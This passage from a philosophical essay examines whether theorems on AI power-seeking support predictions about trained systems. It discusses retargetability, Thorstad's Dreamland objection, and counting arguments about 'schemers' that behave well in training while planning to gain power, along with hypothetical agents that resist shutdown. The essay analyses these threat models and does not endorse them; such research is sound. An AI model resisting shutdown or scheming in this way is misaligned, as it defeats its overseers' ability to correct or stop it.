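A match between the predicted and observed sex ratios is weak evidence for the model here. About half of a male mammal's sperm carry an X chromosome and half carry a Y, so inheritance would produce roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters even if nothing were currently selecting for them. Selection may explain why this mechanism persists, but the even ratio alone can't show that. Other models also produce the ratio. *Sustainable sex ratio in lattice populations* (2006) offers a simulation of mating animals on a grid as an explanation for why the ratio is near one half in so many species.

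Better evidence comes from cases where the optimal share of sons varies. In 1967 the biologist William Hamilton considered insects that mate where they hatch, before the females disperse. If only a few mothers have laid eggs in one place, a mother's sons compete mostly with each other for mates, so additional sons are wasted. With n mothers, the best share of sons in the simplest version of the model is (n − 1)/2n. That is one quarter for two mothers, 45 per cent for ten, and close to one half for a large number. Many wasps can adjust their share of sons because they control the sex of an egg by fertilizing it or not. Biologists who counted the young of such wasps found that the share of sons rises with the number of mothers, roughly as the formula predicts, a pattern that an even split of sex chromosomes would not produce.

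So Fisher's reasoning applies even to animals that can't calculate, because selection brings the trait close to the optimum, as studies of animals have shown. A forecast about trained policies based on optimal ones needs comparable evidence that training brings policies close to the optimum.

### Must the false assumptions come out?

In *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* (2013), Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that scientists can learn from models even if nobody has established that they represent anything real. He had earlier made a similar argument about economics, using Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model as an example. Schelling placed two groups of residents on a board and let each resident move if too few neighbours belonged to the same group. Even when every resident would be content in a local minority, the board ends up divided into large separate blocks. No one had shown that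 the board resembles a particular city, but Grüne-Yanoff thinks the result still gives people a reason to be less confident that segregation requires strong prejudice.

Roberto Fumagalli disagreed in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016). He argued that defenders of this view had not identified what about such models lets us learn about real things. If the board has no known resemblance to a city, we can learn only about boards from its behaviour. Someone who finds it instructive is probably relying on other knowledge, for instance that people move house and notice who lives next door.

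Part of this dispute is about the word "minimal". Grüne-Yanoff uses it for models with no established link to the world, whereas Fisher's model has few factors but includes one that biologists can look for in a real population. Fumagalli's argument is strong against models without such a link, except when they are used against claims of impossibility so general that any counterexample, however artificial, refutes them. Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which resists shutdown without any survival instinct, was such a counterexample. Lorenzo Casini argues in *Not-so-minimal Models* that simple models can also explain how things actually are, provided that their results hold outside the model (external validity).

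A related debate concerns how to establish this. Ernan McMullin, who introduced the term "Galilean idealization" in 1985, thought that scientists justify a false assumption by removing it and seeing what still holds. Weisberg took the aim to be "complete representation" of the target. Critics such as Angela Potochnik have replied that scientists seldom attempt this and often don't want to. Luo and Chua accept that nobody can restore every detail, since even the best theories in physics are expected to break down somewhere. They still think that scientists have to check their idealizations, but that comparing a model with something more realistic is enough, even if that is also idealized.

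The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. The van der Waals equation puts both effects back with two constants, a and b:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

For one mole of nitrogen at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation give pressures that differ by less than 0.1%. In 0.1 litres, the ideal law gives about 250 bar and the van der Waals equation about 270. The comparison justifies using the ideal law for thin gases and shows roughly how wrong it becomes for dense ones, although the van der Waals equation is itself only approximate. Luo and Chua hold that this kind of justification always applies to a limited range of conditions, and that how much error is acceptable depends on what the model is for.

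Sometimes there is no constant to adjust. The first exact models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that the singularities inside them came from that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved, by different methods, that singularities occur without the symmetry, under much more general conditions. This is a form of robustness analysis, which checks whether a result still holds when someone changes a model's assumptions or builds the model differently. Luo and Chua also count comparison with measurements as robustness analysis, if successive refinements bring a model closer to a wide range of data and the remaining errors are consistent enough to show where the model is safe to use.

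None of this works if a small departure from the ideal makes a large difference. Ronald Laymon, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, required that a system behave more like the ideal system the closer it comes to the ideal. The earlier environment with final places X, Y and Z fails this test because even slight discounting makes going north the wrong choice for more than half of the reward functions.

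### Could, tends to, will

Much of the disagreement about what a model shows comes from failing to distinguish three conclusions. The conditions for each, given below, draw on the arguments above, and each conclusion requires more than the one before it.

| Conclusion | What someone has to show |
|---|---|
| This could happen | The result follows from the assumptions. If the conclusion is about real systems, some real system could come close to meeting those assumptions. |
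| This factor pushes that way | The real system contains the factor. In the model, changing the factor changes the result, and reasonable changes to the other assumptions don't reverse it. Some process makes the real system respond to the factor. |
| This will happen, or probably will | All of the above. Factors that push the other way are too weak to prevent the result. The system is close enough to the ideal case, within a known margin of error. If the conclusion is a probability, the model weights each case by how likely it is in reality. |

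Fisher's argument is valuable even as a claim about what could happen. Fisher showed that selection among parents could produce an even sex ratio, although a herd would grow faster with fewer males because one male can father young with many females. Accepting this doesn't require data on a particular herd.

A claim that a factor pushes in some direction describes a real influence, which other influences may hide. Gravity pulls a feather down even while a draught carries it upward. A species with an uneven sex ratio doesn't refute Fisher's argument, because something else may be affecting the ratio. But the influence has to exist in the species being explained. Males have more young on average than females wherever males are rarer, but this doesn't change the sex ratio unless parents differ in an inherited tendency to have sons. Hamilton's wasps also show why the other assumptions need testing.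 Fisher's argument relies on the seemingly harmless simplification that animals find mates across the whole population. When brothers instead compete for the same few females, the best ratio is no longer one half.

Predicting what will happen requires knowing the size of an effect as well as its direction. To predict the sex ratio in a species of wasp, a biologist must know how many mothers usually lay in one place and how closely the wasps follow the optimum. Past counts give the margin of error for a familiar species, but there are no past counts for a new kind of system, so the prediction depends on knowing how quickly the result weakens as the system moves away from the ideal.

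## Which single factor do the theorems isolate?

The 2021 theorems assume an agent that always finds the best plan and an environment that offers more outcomes on one side of a choice than on the other. Either assumption could explain the result. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli added a third candidate, which is how easily one can redirect a decision procedure from one outcome to another. One can tell the three apart by changing each in turn and checking whether the result still holds.

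The environment is the easiest factor to change. Removing the apple from the simplified Pac-Man game leaves the player to choose between death and a cherry. Two different utilities can be assigned to these outcomes in two ways, one making death optimal and the other making the cherry optimal. The tendency to survive therefore disappears, although the player optimizes as well as before.

Adding outcomes has the opposite effect. The more copies of the smaller side the larger side contains, the larger the majority. Turner and Tadepalli apply this to a small environment from the 2021 paper, where the agent can end up in an inescapable terminal state or stay in any of three others. The earlier theorem guaranteed that at least half of the reward functions in every orbit favour avoiding the terminal state, and the new one raises this bound to three quarters. They suggest that in the full Pac-Man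 game, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

The theorems require copies, not just a higher count, so "more outcomes" is shorthand. Suppose that going left leads to certain death, while going right offers two gambles: an 80 per cent chance of the cherry and 20 per cent of the apple, or the reverse. The right side has more options and more outcomes. But if the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, death is optimal in four of the six assignments, because the best gamble is worth 7.2 when death is worth 10, and 8 when death is worth 9. The extra outcomes count only if the agent can bring them about as reliably as those on the other side.

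### Redirecting a decision procedure

Testing whether the results depend on optimality requires a theorem that also covers agents that don't optimize. Let θ be the setting that directs a decision procedure. For a maximizer, θ is the utility function, but it could be any input we can reshuffle. Let A and B be the two sets of outcomes in a choice, with B usually the larger, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in A under setting θ. A setting is "A-favouring" if f(A | θ) is greater than f(B | θ).

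A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is a single reshuffling that turns every A-favouring setting into a B-favouring one. It is *n-fold retargetable* if, for each orbit, one can find n reshufflings that meet three conditions:

1. Each of them turns every A-favouring setting in the orbit into a B-favouring one.
2. The new settings are all ones that the procedure accepts.
3. Two different reshufflings never produce the same new setting, even when they start from different A-favouring settings.

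Theorem 3.6 states that every orbit of an n-fold retargetable procedure contains at least n times as many B-favouring settings as A-favouring ones. The proof is a count:

1. Suppose that an orbit contains k A-favouring settings.
2. The first reshuffling turns them into B-favouring settings. There are k of these as well, because a reshuffling is reversible and can't merge two settings into one.
3. Each of the other reshufflings also produces k B-favouring settings.
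4. By the third condition, the n groups don't overlap, so together they contain nk settings.

In the Pac-Man table, k and n are both 2, which gives the four rows in which survival is best. The third condition is necessary. In an example from the paper's appendix, a procedure has three death-favouring settings, each with two survival-favouring partners. Each partner is shared by two of the death-favouring settings, so there are only three partners and the orbit splits evenly.

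This proof requires only that whenever the procedure favours A, there are n separate ways to make it favour something else. It doesn't use the concepts of reward or a best outcome.

### The same game with worse players

Turner and Tadepalli test the theorem on a range of decision rules. The table below applies some of them to the three Pac-Man outcomes, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. For each rule, it counts how many of the six ways of assigning these utilities to the outcomes make the player more likely to survive, more likely to die, or equally likely to do either. The last column averages the chance of survival over all six.

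| Player | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equal | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Picks the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann-rational, temperature 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Draws two outcomes at random, takes the better | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Picks at random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
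| "Stubborn": always picks death | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A Boltzmann-rational player chooses each outcome with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility and T is a "temperature". The higher the temperature, the more often the player picks something worse than the best outcome. At a temperature of 1, it behaves almost like a maximizer and dies 99.3 per cent of the time when death is worth 10. Above a temperature of about 10.4, it is more likely to survive than to die in all six assignments, because even when death is the best outcome, the player is more likely to choose one of the two fruits.

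A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. With a threshold of 3, two outcomes always pass. If death is one of them, the satisficer is equally likely to live or die, and otherwise it lives. The paper's caption gives two thirds as the share of strict wins for every rule in the table, but this satisficer's share is one third. The theorem still holds, because it requires n times as many wins as losses and there are no losses.

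All the players except the stubborn one have the same average chance of survival, because they look only at utilities when they choose. Over the six assignments, each outcome has each utility equally often, so these players choose each outcome a third of the time on average. Two of the three outcomes involve survival, so the average chance of survival is two-thirds. Switching to another rule that uses only utilities can change the chance of survival under particular assignments, but it can't change the average.

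The general result covers any procedure that chooses using only the options' expected utilities, provided that B contains n copies of A and the reshufflings leave the full set of options unchanged. This includes quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of the options. Jessica Taylor proposed them in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizers. But Turner and Tadepalli proved their result only for quantilizers that start by treating all options as equally likely. They conjectured that it also holds if every option in B starts out at least as likely as any option in A. Neither the theorem nor the conjecture covers quantilizers that start by treating the options in A as more likely.

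So optimality, in the sense of picking the best outcome, is not the factor. Having more outcomes of one kind than another isn't enough either. The stubborn player has two ways to live and one way to die, but no setting makes it live.

The formal definition of retargetability covers more than the name suggests, so retargetability doesn't seem to be the single factor. The definition only constrains what happens when a setting favours A. The random chooser has no such settings, so it passes trivially, although no setting affects what it does. A player that always survived would pass for the same reason, even though settings would affect it no more than they affect the player that always dies.

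Another of the paper's examples shows that the tendency need not come from the environment. This player takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. Five of the six settings therefore favour survival, but that ratio has nothing to do with there being two kinds of fruit. It would be just as easy to build a player that survives only if the number is 1, and then most settings would favour death in the same game.

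The theorems therefore isolate one factor, which is that some options lead to more outcomes than others. This affects a procedure's choices only if the procedure doesn't favour particular outcomes in advance. Neither intelligence nor the pursuit of a goal explains the count. Fisher's argument about sex ratios had a similar requirement, that parents differ in an inherited tendency to have sons.

### What does a random chooser seek?

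In the theorems, "seeking" power describes where an action leads, whatever the player's reasons for taking it. Going right leads to a junction with two fruits, so a player that goes right counts as seeking power. In this sense, even a player that picks outcomes from a hat "tends to seek power".

"Tends" is also a technical word, and it applies only across the collection of possible settings. A maximizer with a known utility function either goes right or doesn't. Turner and Tadepalli keep to this distinction when they discuss learning, treating retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. In an online exchange about the theorems, Elstner accepted that Turner's work shows only that selecting from an ensemble of agents in this way yields power-seeking ones. This is a weaker claim than that a particular agent is likely to seek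 power.

The word "seeking" still has some meaning for the random chooser in the table, because it is a competent agent with a randomly chosen goal. Once it has drawn the apple, it heads for the apple and avoids the ghost on the way, just as a maximizer would if the apple had the highest utility. A player that pressed buttons at random would soon run into a ghost. A footnote in the 2022 paper makes the same distinction between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

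All the players in the table can therefore bring about whatever outcome they pick, as the theorems assume. The test varies how the players choose but not this ability, so it doesn't show that a result about survival would hold for agents without it.

Any special connection with survival does disappear. Suppose the game has ten different "game over" screens, each counted as a separate outcome, and only two kinds of fruit. The random chooser now dies five times out of six, and a maximizer dies under five sixths of the reshuffled utility functions. Someone who wanted to live would not care how many distinct ways of dying there were. These players "prefer" survival only where it leads to more outcomes, and only in the sense that more settings lead them to survive.

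The result holds for maximizers, minimizers and lotteries alike, so it doesn't depend on the details of rational choice. This supports one part of the minimal-model reading. But the same generality weakens another part, because the result can't explain why more intelligent agents in particular would seek power. That explanation has to come from how intelligence affects competence or retargetability, which the paper's main example addresses.

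### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. It is difficult for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether agents trained on it will tend to leave the first room. Staying there limits what they can eventually achieve.

They start with only the first move, which has five possible actions, including "down". A learner tries actions for T rounds, usually repeating the best one so far but sometimes exploring, and then settles on whichever seems best. If it explores with probability ε, the chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)^T. For ε = 0.1 and 100 rounds, that is about 8 per cent. They prove that such a learner is fourfold retargetable away from "down", so at least four times as many settings favour the other actions. The proof covers a real learning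 process, though a very simple one with five choices and fixed rewards.

A tendency toward certain actions can conflict with a tendency toward certain outcomes. Suppose that every first move except "down" is fatal. If changing a procedure's setting redirects it among actions, it will tend to choose one of the other four moves and die, but if the change redirects it among the rooms where it ends up, it will tend to go down and live. The same theorem applies to both cases, so we can't draw a conclusion about survival without knowing which of the two the setting redirects.

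The next step is to consider the screen the player sees after 1,000 moves, with a reward function that can give any number to any screen. Far more of the possible screens require leaving the first room than staying in it, because leaving gives access to more places and more combinations of points and items. A maximizer is therefore retargetable many times over towards leaving, while a player that picks a final screen at random tends to leave, whatever the setting. Because the rewards depend on screens, this analysis also doesn't assume that the agent can see the full state of the game.

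For actual reinforcement learning, Turner and Tadepalli use a simpler reward, which gives the agent a fixed amount for each type of item it holds at the end. Changing the setting swaps these amounts, for example between keys and swords. The paper then compares three algorithms.

- DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, scored zero in published experiments, so it never even reached the first key. Changing the value of items it never finds can't affect what it learns. It stays in the first room under every setting, much like the stubborn player.
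- A hypothetical algorithm that can explore three more rooms could find a sword. If it stayed in the first room because keys were worth more than swords, swapping the two values would send it out to get the sword. It is therefore simply retargetable.
- Go-Explore, which was designed for games with rare rewards, can probably find many more combinations of items, so they expect it to be more retargetable still.

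The second case is less informative than it looks. The combinations listed for this algorithm include a sword and a key together, which are worth more than a key alone if both have positive value. An algorithm that reliably found the best combination would therefore leave under every setting, and the swap would have nothing to redirect. The swap matters only for a learner that doesn't reliably find the best combination, and the argument includes no account of how such a learner behaves.

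From these cases, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, since much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from being able to train an agent for many tasks. Greater capability would then produce stronger tendencies to seek power. They think training an agent in 2022 was safe because such agents could not learn the complicated behaviour needed to resist shutdown, not because they lacked an incentive to resist.

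This argument assumes that the reinforcement learner explores enough to discover the outcomes that require power. It also assumes that swapping the rewards swaps what the trained agent does, which is doubtful when some outcomes are much harder to learn than others. In the paper's example, an agent rewarded for staying at the start easily learns to do so, but most algorithms of the time could not learn to finish the game if that reward moved to the final screen. The analysis also excludes the all-zero reward function, because an agent trained without reward tends to stay in the first room and reshuffling the rewards cannot change that.

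The most important assumption is that different rewards produce agents with correspondingly different goals. Turner and Tadepalli call this speculation and compare it to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change their priorities. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they use "reward function" loosely, since a capable agent does not necessarily pursue the reward that trained it. Turner now doubts that the results apply to trained systems.

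### Galilean or minimalist?

Turner and colleagues' stated plans in 2021 fit the Galilean reading. They expected their conclusions to extend to learned policies, and they left suboptimal policies, partially observable environments and nearly matching sets of outcomes to future work.

The same paper also offers some support for the minimalist reading, because it traces power-seeking to symmetries in the environment. On that reading, optimality just makes the effect of those symmetries easy to see. The 2022 paper goes further and states that optimality is not required. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes both papers as chapters and likewise presents the research as a study of how an environment's structure creates incentives to seek power.

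One test for a harmless idealization, which *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes, is whether replacing it with a correct assumption would make much difference to the model's predictions. Optimality gives different results on this test because it combines several assumptions:

| Part of "optimality" | What happens without it | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the best outcome | The majority survives for any rule that depends only on expected utilities | Minimalist |
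| The agent can bring about what it picks | The result can fail, as with DQN | Galilean |
| The agent's goal is the reward function | Unknown beyond very simple learners | Galilean, if anyone can remove it |

The minimalist case is unusually strong for the first part, because the theorem about expected utilities is the kind of mathematical argument for irrelevance that Batterman and Rice lacked in biology. The theorem defines a class of procedures and proves that the differences between them don't affect the majority, but it does not show that a trained neural network belongs to the class.

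For the other two parts, the Galilean reading depends on agents close to the ideal behaving much like it. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a procedure changes step by step and approaches one whose settings mostly favour B, then, under mild conditions, its own settings will mostly favour B after some finite number of steps. Their example is value iteration, a standard method that computes an optimal policy through repeated improvement.

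The conditions matter because of cases like the satisficer in the table, which has two wins, no losses and four ties. A procedure could converge to it while remaining slightly more likely to die in each of the four tied cases. It would then have two wins and four losses at every finite step, and the majority for survival would appear only in the limit. This can't happen for a single orbit without ties, because there are finitely many comparisons and each eventually settles. Even then, different orbits may take different numbers of steps, and there may be no number that is enough for all of them.

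Luo and Chua distinguish three ways to check an idealization: within a model, between models and by measurement. The 2022 paper relies on the first two, and it bases its conclusions about DQN on scores published by others. A direct measurement would involve training the same algorithm on a set of reward functions and their reshufflings, then counting how many of the resulting agents leave the room.

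## Does "most reward functions" tell us which ones are likely?

Suppose someone trained an algorithm on a reward function and all its reshufflings, and two thirds of the resulting agents left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. That fraction would apply to agents whose reward functions an experimenter had spread evenly over an orbit. Developers instead choose a few reward functions for their own reasons, so we need to know which ones they tend to choose before we can say how likely a real system is to resist shutdown.

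The theorems count every member of an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues note this in a footnote and add that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. At the end of the paper, they write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever the theorems' conditions hold. But we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply in one sentence that it may still be hard to specify members of the orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

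"Hard" could mean that such reward functions are rare or that people have trouble finding them, and the theorems bear only on rarity. Something rare can still be easy to find. Only one of the 180 ways to arrange the letters of "coffee" spells the word, but most people type it correctly. Similarly, a reward function that gives every state the same number is about the easiest to write down, and it gives an agent no reason to avoid shutdown, though it also gives the agent no reason to do anything useful. If there is a difficulty, it is in finding a reward function that is both useful and harmless. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad (2024) allows that this may be difficult for human designers but says that the difficulty "must be argued for, not assumed".

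The pairing used in the proofs shows how uneven the weights would have to be to overturn a majority. Suppose that each reward function favouring shutdown has n partners of its own that favour staying on. Suppose also that designers are at most r times as likely to choose a shutdown-favouring function as any one of its partners. Adding up over all the pairs gives

P(shutdown favoured) ≤ (r/n) × P(staying on favoured)

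So staying on remains the more likely result as long as r is smaller than n. In the simplified Pac-Man game, n is 2, and a designer with a fairly mild preference for death could reverse the majority. In the full game, where Turner and Tadepalli suggested that perhaps one reward function in a million favours immediate death, the designer's bias would have to be enormous, but people who choose something on purpose often are that biased towards it.

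### Could the agent have had other values?

Thorstad illustrates the problem with a small environment from the 2021 paper. From the starting state, an agent can shut itself down permanently or enter one of two rooms, which it can't then leave. Beyond the entrance, the right-hand room has two states where the agent can stay, while the left-hand room has one where it can stay and one it can only visit. If the agent values shutdown at 3, the two inner states on the left at 2 each, the two on the right at 1 each and everything else at 0, it shuts itself down. Swapping shutdown's 3 with a 1 on the right makes the agent go right instead, and swapping it with a 2 on the left makes a patient agent go left.

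There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight values. For an agent that maximizes average reward, shutdown is the single best choice in 321 of them, or 19 per cent. The original agent still acts on its own values, so the rearrangements don't affect what it does. Thorstad therefore takes the worry to be about luck: an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have had different values, so if we train many such agents, we should expect many of them to resist. But how easily an agent could have had different values depends on how agents acquire them, and the model doesn't include training.

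Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He finds it implausible that with other parents and other genes he could easily have had the reverse values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping is best in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, but the longer list of crimes doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

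This defeats the inference from the count to a probability, but Thorstad also concludes that even an imperfectly trained superintelligence would reliably learn that removing itself is better than disempowering humanity. The comparison with a person can't establish that, because we know a good deal about how people come to dislike robbing old ladies but much less about how training shapes an AI system's goals. A system could also learn what people consider wrong without caring about it. In his 2024 version, Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation and insists that anyone who thinks a superintelligence would lack the motivation has to argue for it. The claim that it would have the motivation also needs an argument.

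Orbits are also a poor model of the mistakes designers make. Few designers would swap the values of helping and robbery by accident. LeCun and Russell were arguing about omissions, such as forgetting a penalty for switching off the human. Leaving out a penalty replaces one number with another, so the resulting reward function is in a different orbit. We therefore can't learn how often designers forget something by counting the members of the intended function's orbit.

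### Dreamland

Thorstad's other objection is that the theorems' own method can also show that harmless behavior tends to be optimal. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, and the agent can go from any of them to any other in one step. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so Proposition 6.9 implies that entering it tends to be optimal. The game with ten "game over" screens and two fruits, in which a maximizer usually died, worked in much the same way.

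The proposition's conditions hold if we assume that the agent can stay in a dream state. Thorstad doesn't state this, saying only that the agent can move from each dream state to every other. An agent that had to keep moving couldn't copy the policy of going to the right-hand room and staying in its better state, so the proposition wouldn't apply. If the agent can stay, three dream states are enough to copy the right-hand room, because we can exchange one entrance for the other and the two inner states for two dream states. The remaining conditions hold because the agent can't return to the start from either place, and each place has only one way in. So at every discount rate, at least as many members of each orbit favour Dreamland as favour the room.

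For average reward, the majority grows with the size of the network. If an agent must choose between the right-hand room and a Dreamland with 98 states in which it can stay, and all the rewards are different, going to Dreamland is optimal in 98 per cent of the reshufflings.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If defenders of the theorems accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers can easily fix the problem by teaching their agents about it. If defenders answer that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them alike, they abandon the style of argument that led to the conclusion about shutdown-avoidance. He has some sympathy with that answer.

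It is the better answer, and defenders can give it without abandoning their whole position. A robot that cares only about coffee values all the dream states equally, so it treats Dreamland as a single outcome. Suppose we allow only reward functions that give every state in Dreamland the same value. Then we can no longer swap the value of a single dream state with that of a state in the right-hand room, because Dreamland would usually end up with two values. We can still swap Dreamland's one value with the value of a state in the room, and if we count outcomes this way, shutdown is outnumbered again.

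However, the robot may care as little about which corner of the office it stands in as about which sheep it counts. If so, the thousands of ways of staying on reduce to a handful that differ in ways relevant to its goals. Defenders therefore need a reason to think that goals distinguish more finely among states outside Dreamland than among states inside it. One plausible reason is that people mostly build AI systems to do things in the world. But this is a claim about the goals that people and training produce, and the theorems don't establish it.

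### How many states are there?

In an online exchange about the 2021 paper, a commenter showed that a modeller can make the majority disappear without changing how the world works. The commenter proposed adding to the environment an "action log" that records every action the agent takes and affects nothing else. Two visits to the same place then count as different states if the agent took different actions beforehand. The states form a tree that branches equally at every point, and they all have the same POWER if their rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution.

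A small version of the Pac-Man game shows the effect. Suppose the log records the player's first two button presses, left or right, and keeps recording after death. There are now four final states instead of three: the cherry, the apple and two deaths that differ only in which button was pressed afterwards. Four different utilities can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and death is best in half of them, up from a third.

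Turner agreed that instrumental convergence disappears for most reward functions over these new states. Such functions can reward any sequence of actions directly, including pointless ones. If we consider only reward functions that ignore the log, optimal policies again tend to avoid shutdown. Turner thought this was closer to the real situation, because the goals we might want to give an agent have a lot of structure and aren't random preferences over histories of button presses.

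The commenter replied that such a log is not unusual, since a room might contain a security camera whose recording is also part of the state. Turner answered that a camera stops recording an agent's choices once the agent has been blown up, whereas the imagined log goes on recording them "supernaturally". That distinction is fair, but Turner's defence still relies on knowing something about goals, because the mathematics allows a reward function that depends on the log.

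Bertrand's paradox is a problem of the same kind in probability theory. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online essay, applies it to predictions about AI. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a straight line is then drawn at random between two points on the circle. The problem is to find the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle.

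| How to draw a random line | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Choose two points on the circle and join them | 1/3 |
| Choose a radius and a point on it, then draw the line through that point at right angles to the radius | 1/2 |
| Choose a point inside the circle and make it the middle of the line | 1/4 |

Each method spreads its choices evenly over something, and the question has no answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn. The essay concludes that people who disagree about the goals of future AI systems should argue about the process that selects those systems. In the theorems, different ways of dividing the world into states correspond to the three methods. Each division gives a correct count of its own reward functions, but no division is neutral, so we can't treat any of these counts as a probability.

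### A count that predicts the wrong result

Researchers can test this kind of inference on neural networks by comparing the count with what training produces. Belrose and Pope (2024) used such a comparison in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* to dispute a related argument about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training while secretly planning to gain power later. According to that argument, almost any goal could motivate scheming, whereas an honest system needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one.

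Their counterexample is a neural network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits, in an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022). There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to assign a sum to every pair, rightly or wrongly, is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

The network trained on 992 problems. The number of assignments that get all of those right is

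19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

An assignment picked at random from this second group would correctly answer about one in 20,000 unseen problems. If training worked like a random pick, the network would have memorized its 992 answers and gotten nearly every other problem wrong. Instead, it learned to solve problems it had not seen.

Counting reshuffled tables leads to the same false prediction. If we keep the 992 training answers in the correct table of sums and reshuffle the other 100 million or so, only about 6,700 of the reshuffled answers are right on average. Nearly every table in this "orbit" is useless, but training still finds something much closer to the original.

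Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that neural networks can represent the bad assignments. Goldstein's group rewarded networks for doing badly on a set of extra examples, and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. The bad networks often had internal settings similar to those of the good ones, but ordinary training didn't produce them.

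Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. They say it works for dice only because people make dice to be fair. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming they were criticizing, answered that some such rule is hard to do without. If you know only that Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. Learning that he recently played golf, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, should hardly change that estimate.

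Carlsmith's point about Bob is reasonable, and it limits what the addition example can prove. A count can be a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but not once we learn that Bob is allergic to soy. Forecasting AI systems is more like the case where we know about the allergy, because we know that people design and test these systems. Turner accepted Belrose and Pope's criticism. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he quoted a draft of their essay at length and wrote that the counting argument for scheming provides "~0 evidence".

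### Counting programs instead

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who had used a counting argument in a talk on deceptive AI, objected in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the essay counted functions when it should have counted programs. A function is a list of inputs and outputs, and many programs can compute the same one. Hubinger's example is a set of points along a straight line. A program that memorizes the points can do anything elsewhere, so there seem to be more ways to memorize them than to learn the line. But a huge number of programs also compute the line, because one can take the shortest and add any amount of code that does nothing.

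Suppose a program for the line takes 10 bits, a program that memorizes the points takes 30, and we pad each with random bits to a length of 100. Then 2⁹⁰ programs begin with the first and 2⁷⁰ begin with the second, so the line gets about a million times as many. Memorizing would match that only if about a million different 30-bit programs did it. This way of counting favors simple patterns, so the count no longer implies that a learner will memorize.

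Neural networks don't run programs of this kind, but many settings of a network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) also compute the same function. If simple functions occupy more of the space of possible settings, counting settings could explain why networks generalize. Hubinger accepted this kind of counting in principle but thought that nobody understood the space well enough to do it effectively. The reply in defense of the essay was that the correct version of the count weights each setting by its probability under the random process that sets the parameters before training. Those probabilities describe a real process, so on this view the result isn't an indifference argument.

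Belrose and Pope had also pointed out that wider networks usually generalize better, although they can represent more bad functions. Hubinger suggested that larger networks favour simplicity more strongly because they can include programs that need more computation. He supported this partly by assuming that a learner generalizes only to the extent that it favours simple patterns. Given that assumption, the success of large networks shows that they favour simplicity, but it can't also be independent evidence for the assumption.

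Hubinger's reply doesn't support reading the power-seeking theorems as probabilities. Another commenter in the thread doubted that serious arguments about scheming had ever spread probability evenly over functions, since they usually mention "bits" and "complexity". But the theorems do count functions, regardless of how long each function's shortest description is, so by Hubinger's standard they use the wrong space for estimating probabilities.

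It is also unclear what would happen if we weighted reward functions by simplicity. "One point for being switched off" and "one point for each cup of coffee" are both short, and which is shorter depends on the language used to describe them. The result would therefore depend on the choice of language, as it did before on the division into states. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, argued that the simplicity and counting arguments are equivalent. A specification that leaves the goal blank, to be filled by whatever random bits are in memory, is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness". In that case, a preference for short specifications again produces a wide spread of goals.

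A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* considered all the possible parameter settings of an enormous language model. Some fraction would give a superintelligence, and the commenter thought only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. The essay's author replied that of all the DNA sequences that could build something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would build blobs of brain. Yet it isn't very hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author admitted that nobody knows how hard it is to do the same for "don't kill us". The reply therefore doesn't show that friendly systems are likely, but it does explain why their rarity among possible settings is weak evidence that they are unlikely.

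### What the weights would have to represent

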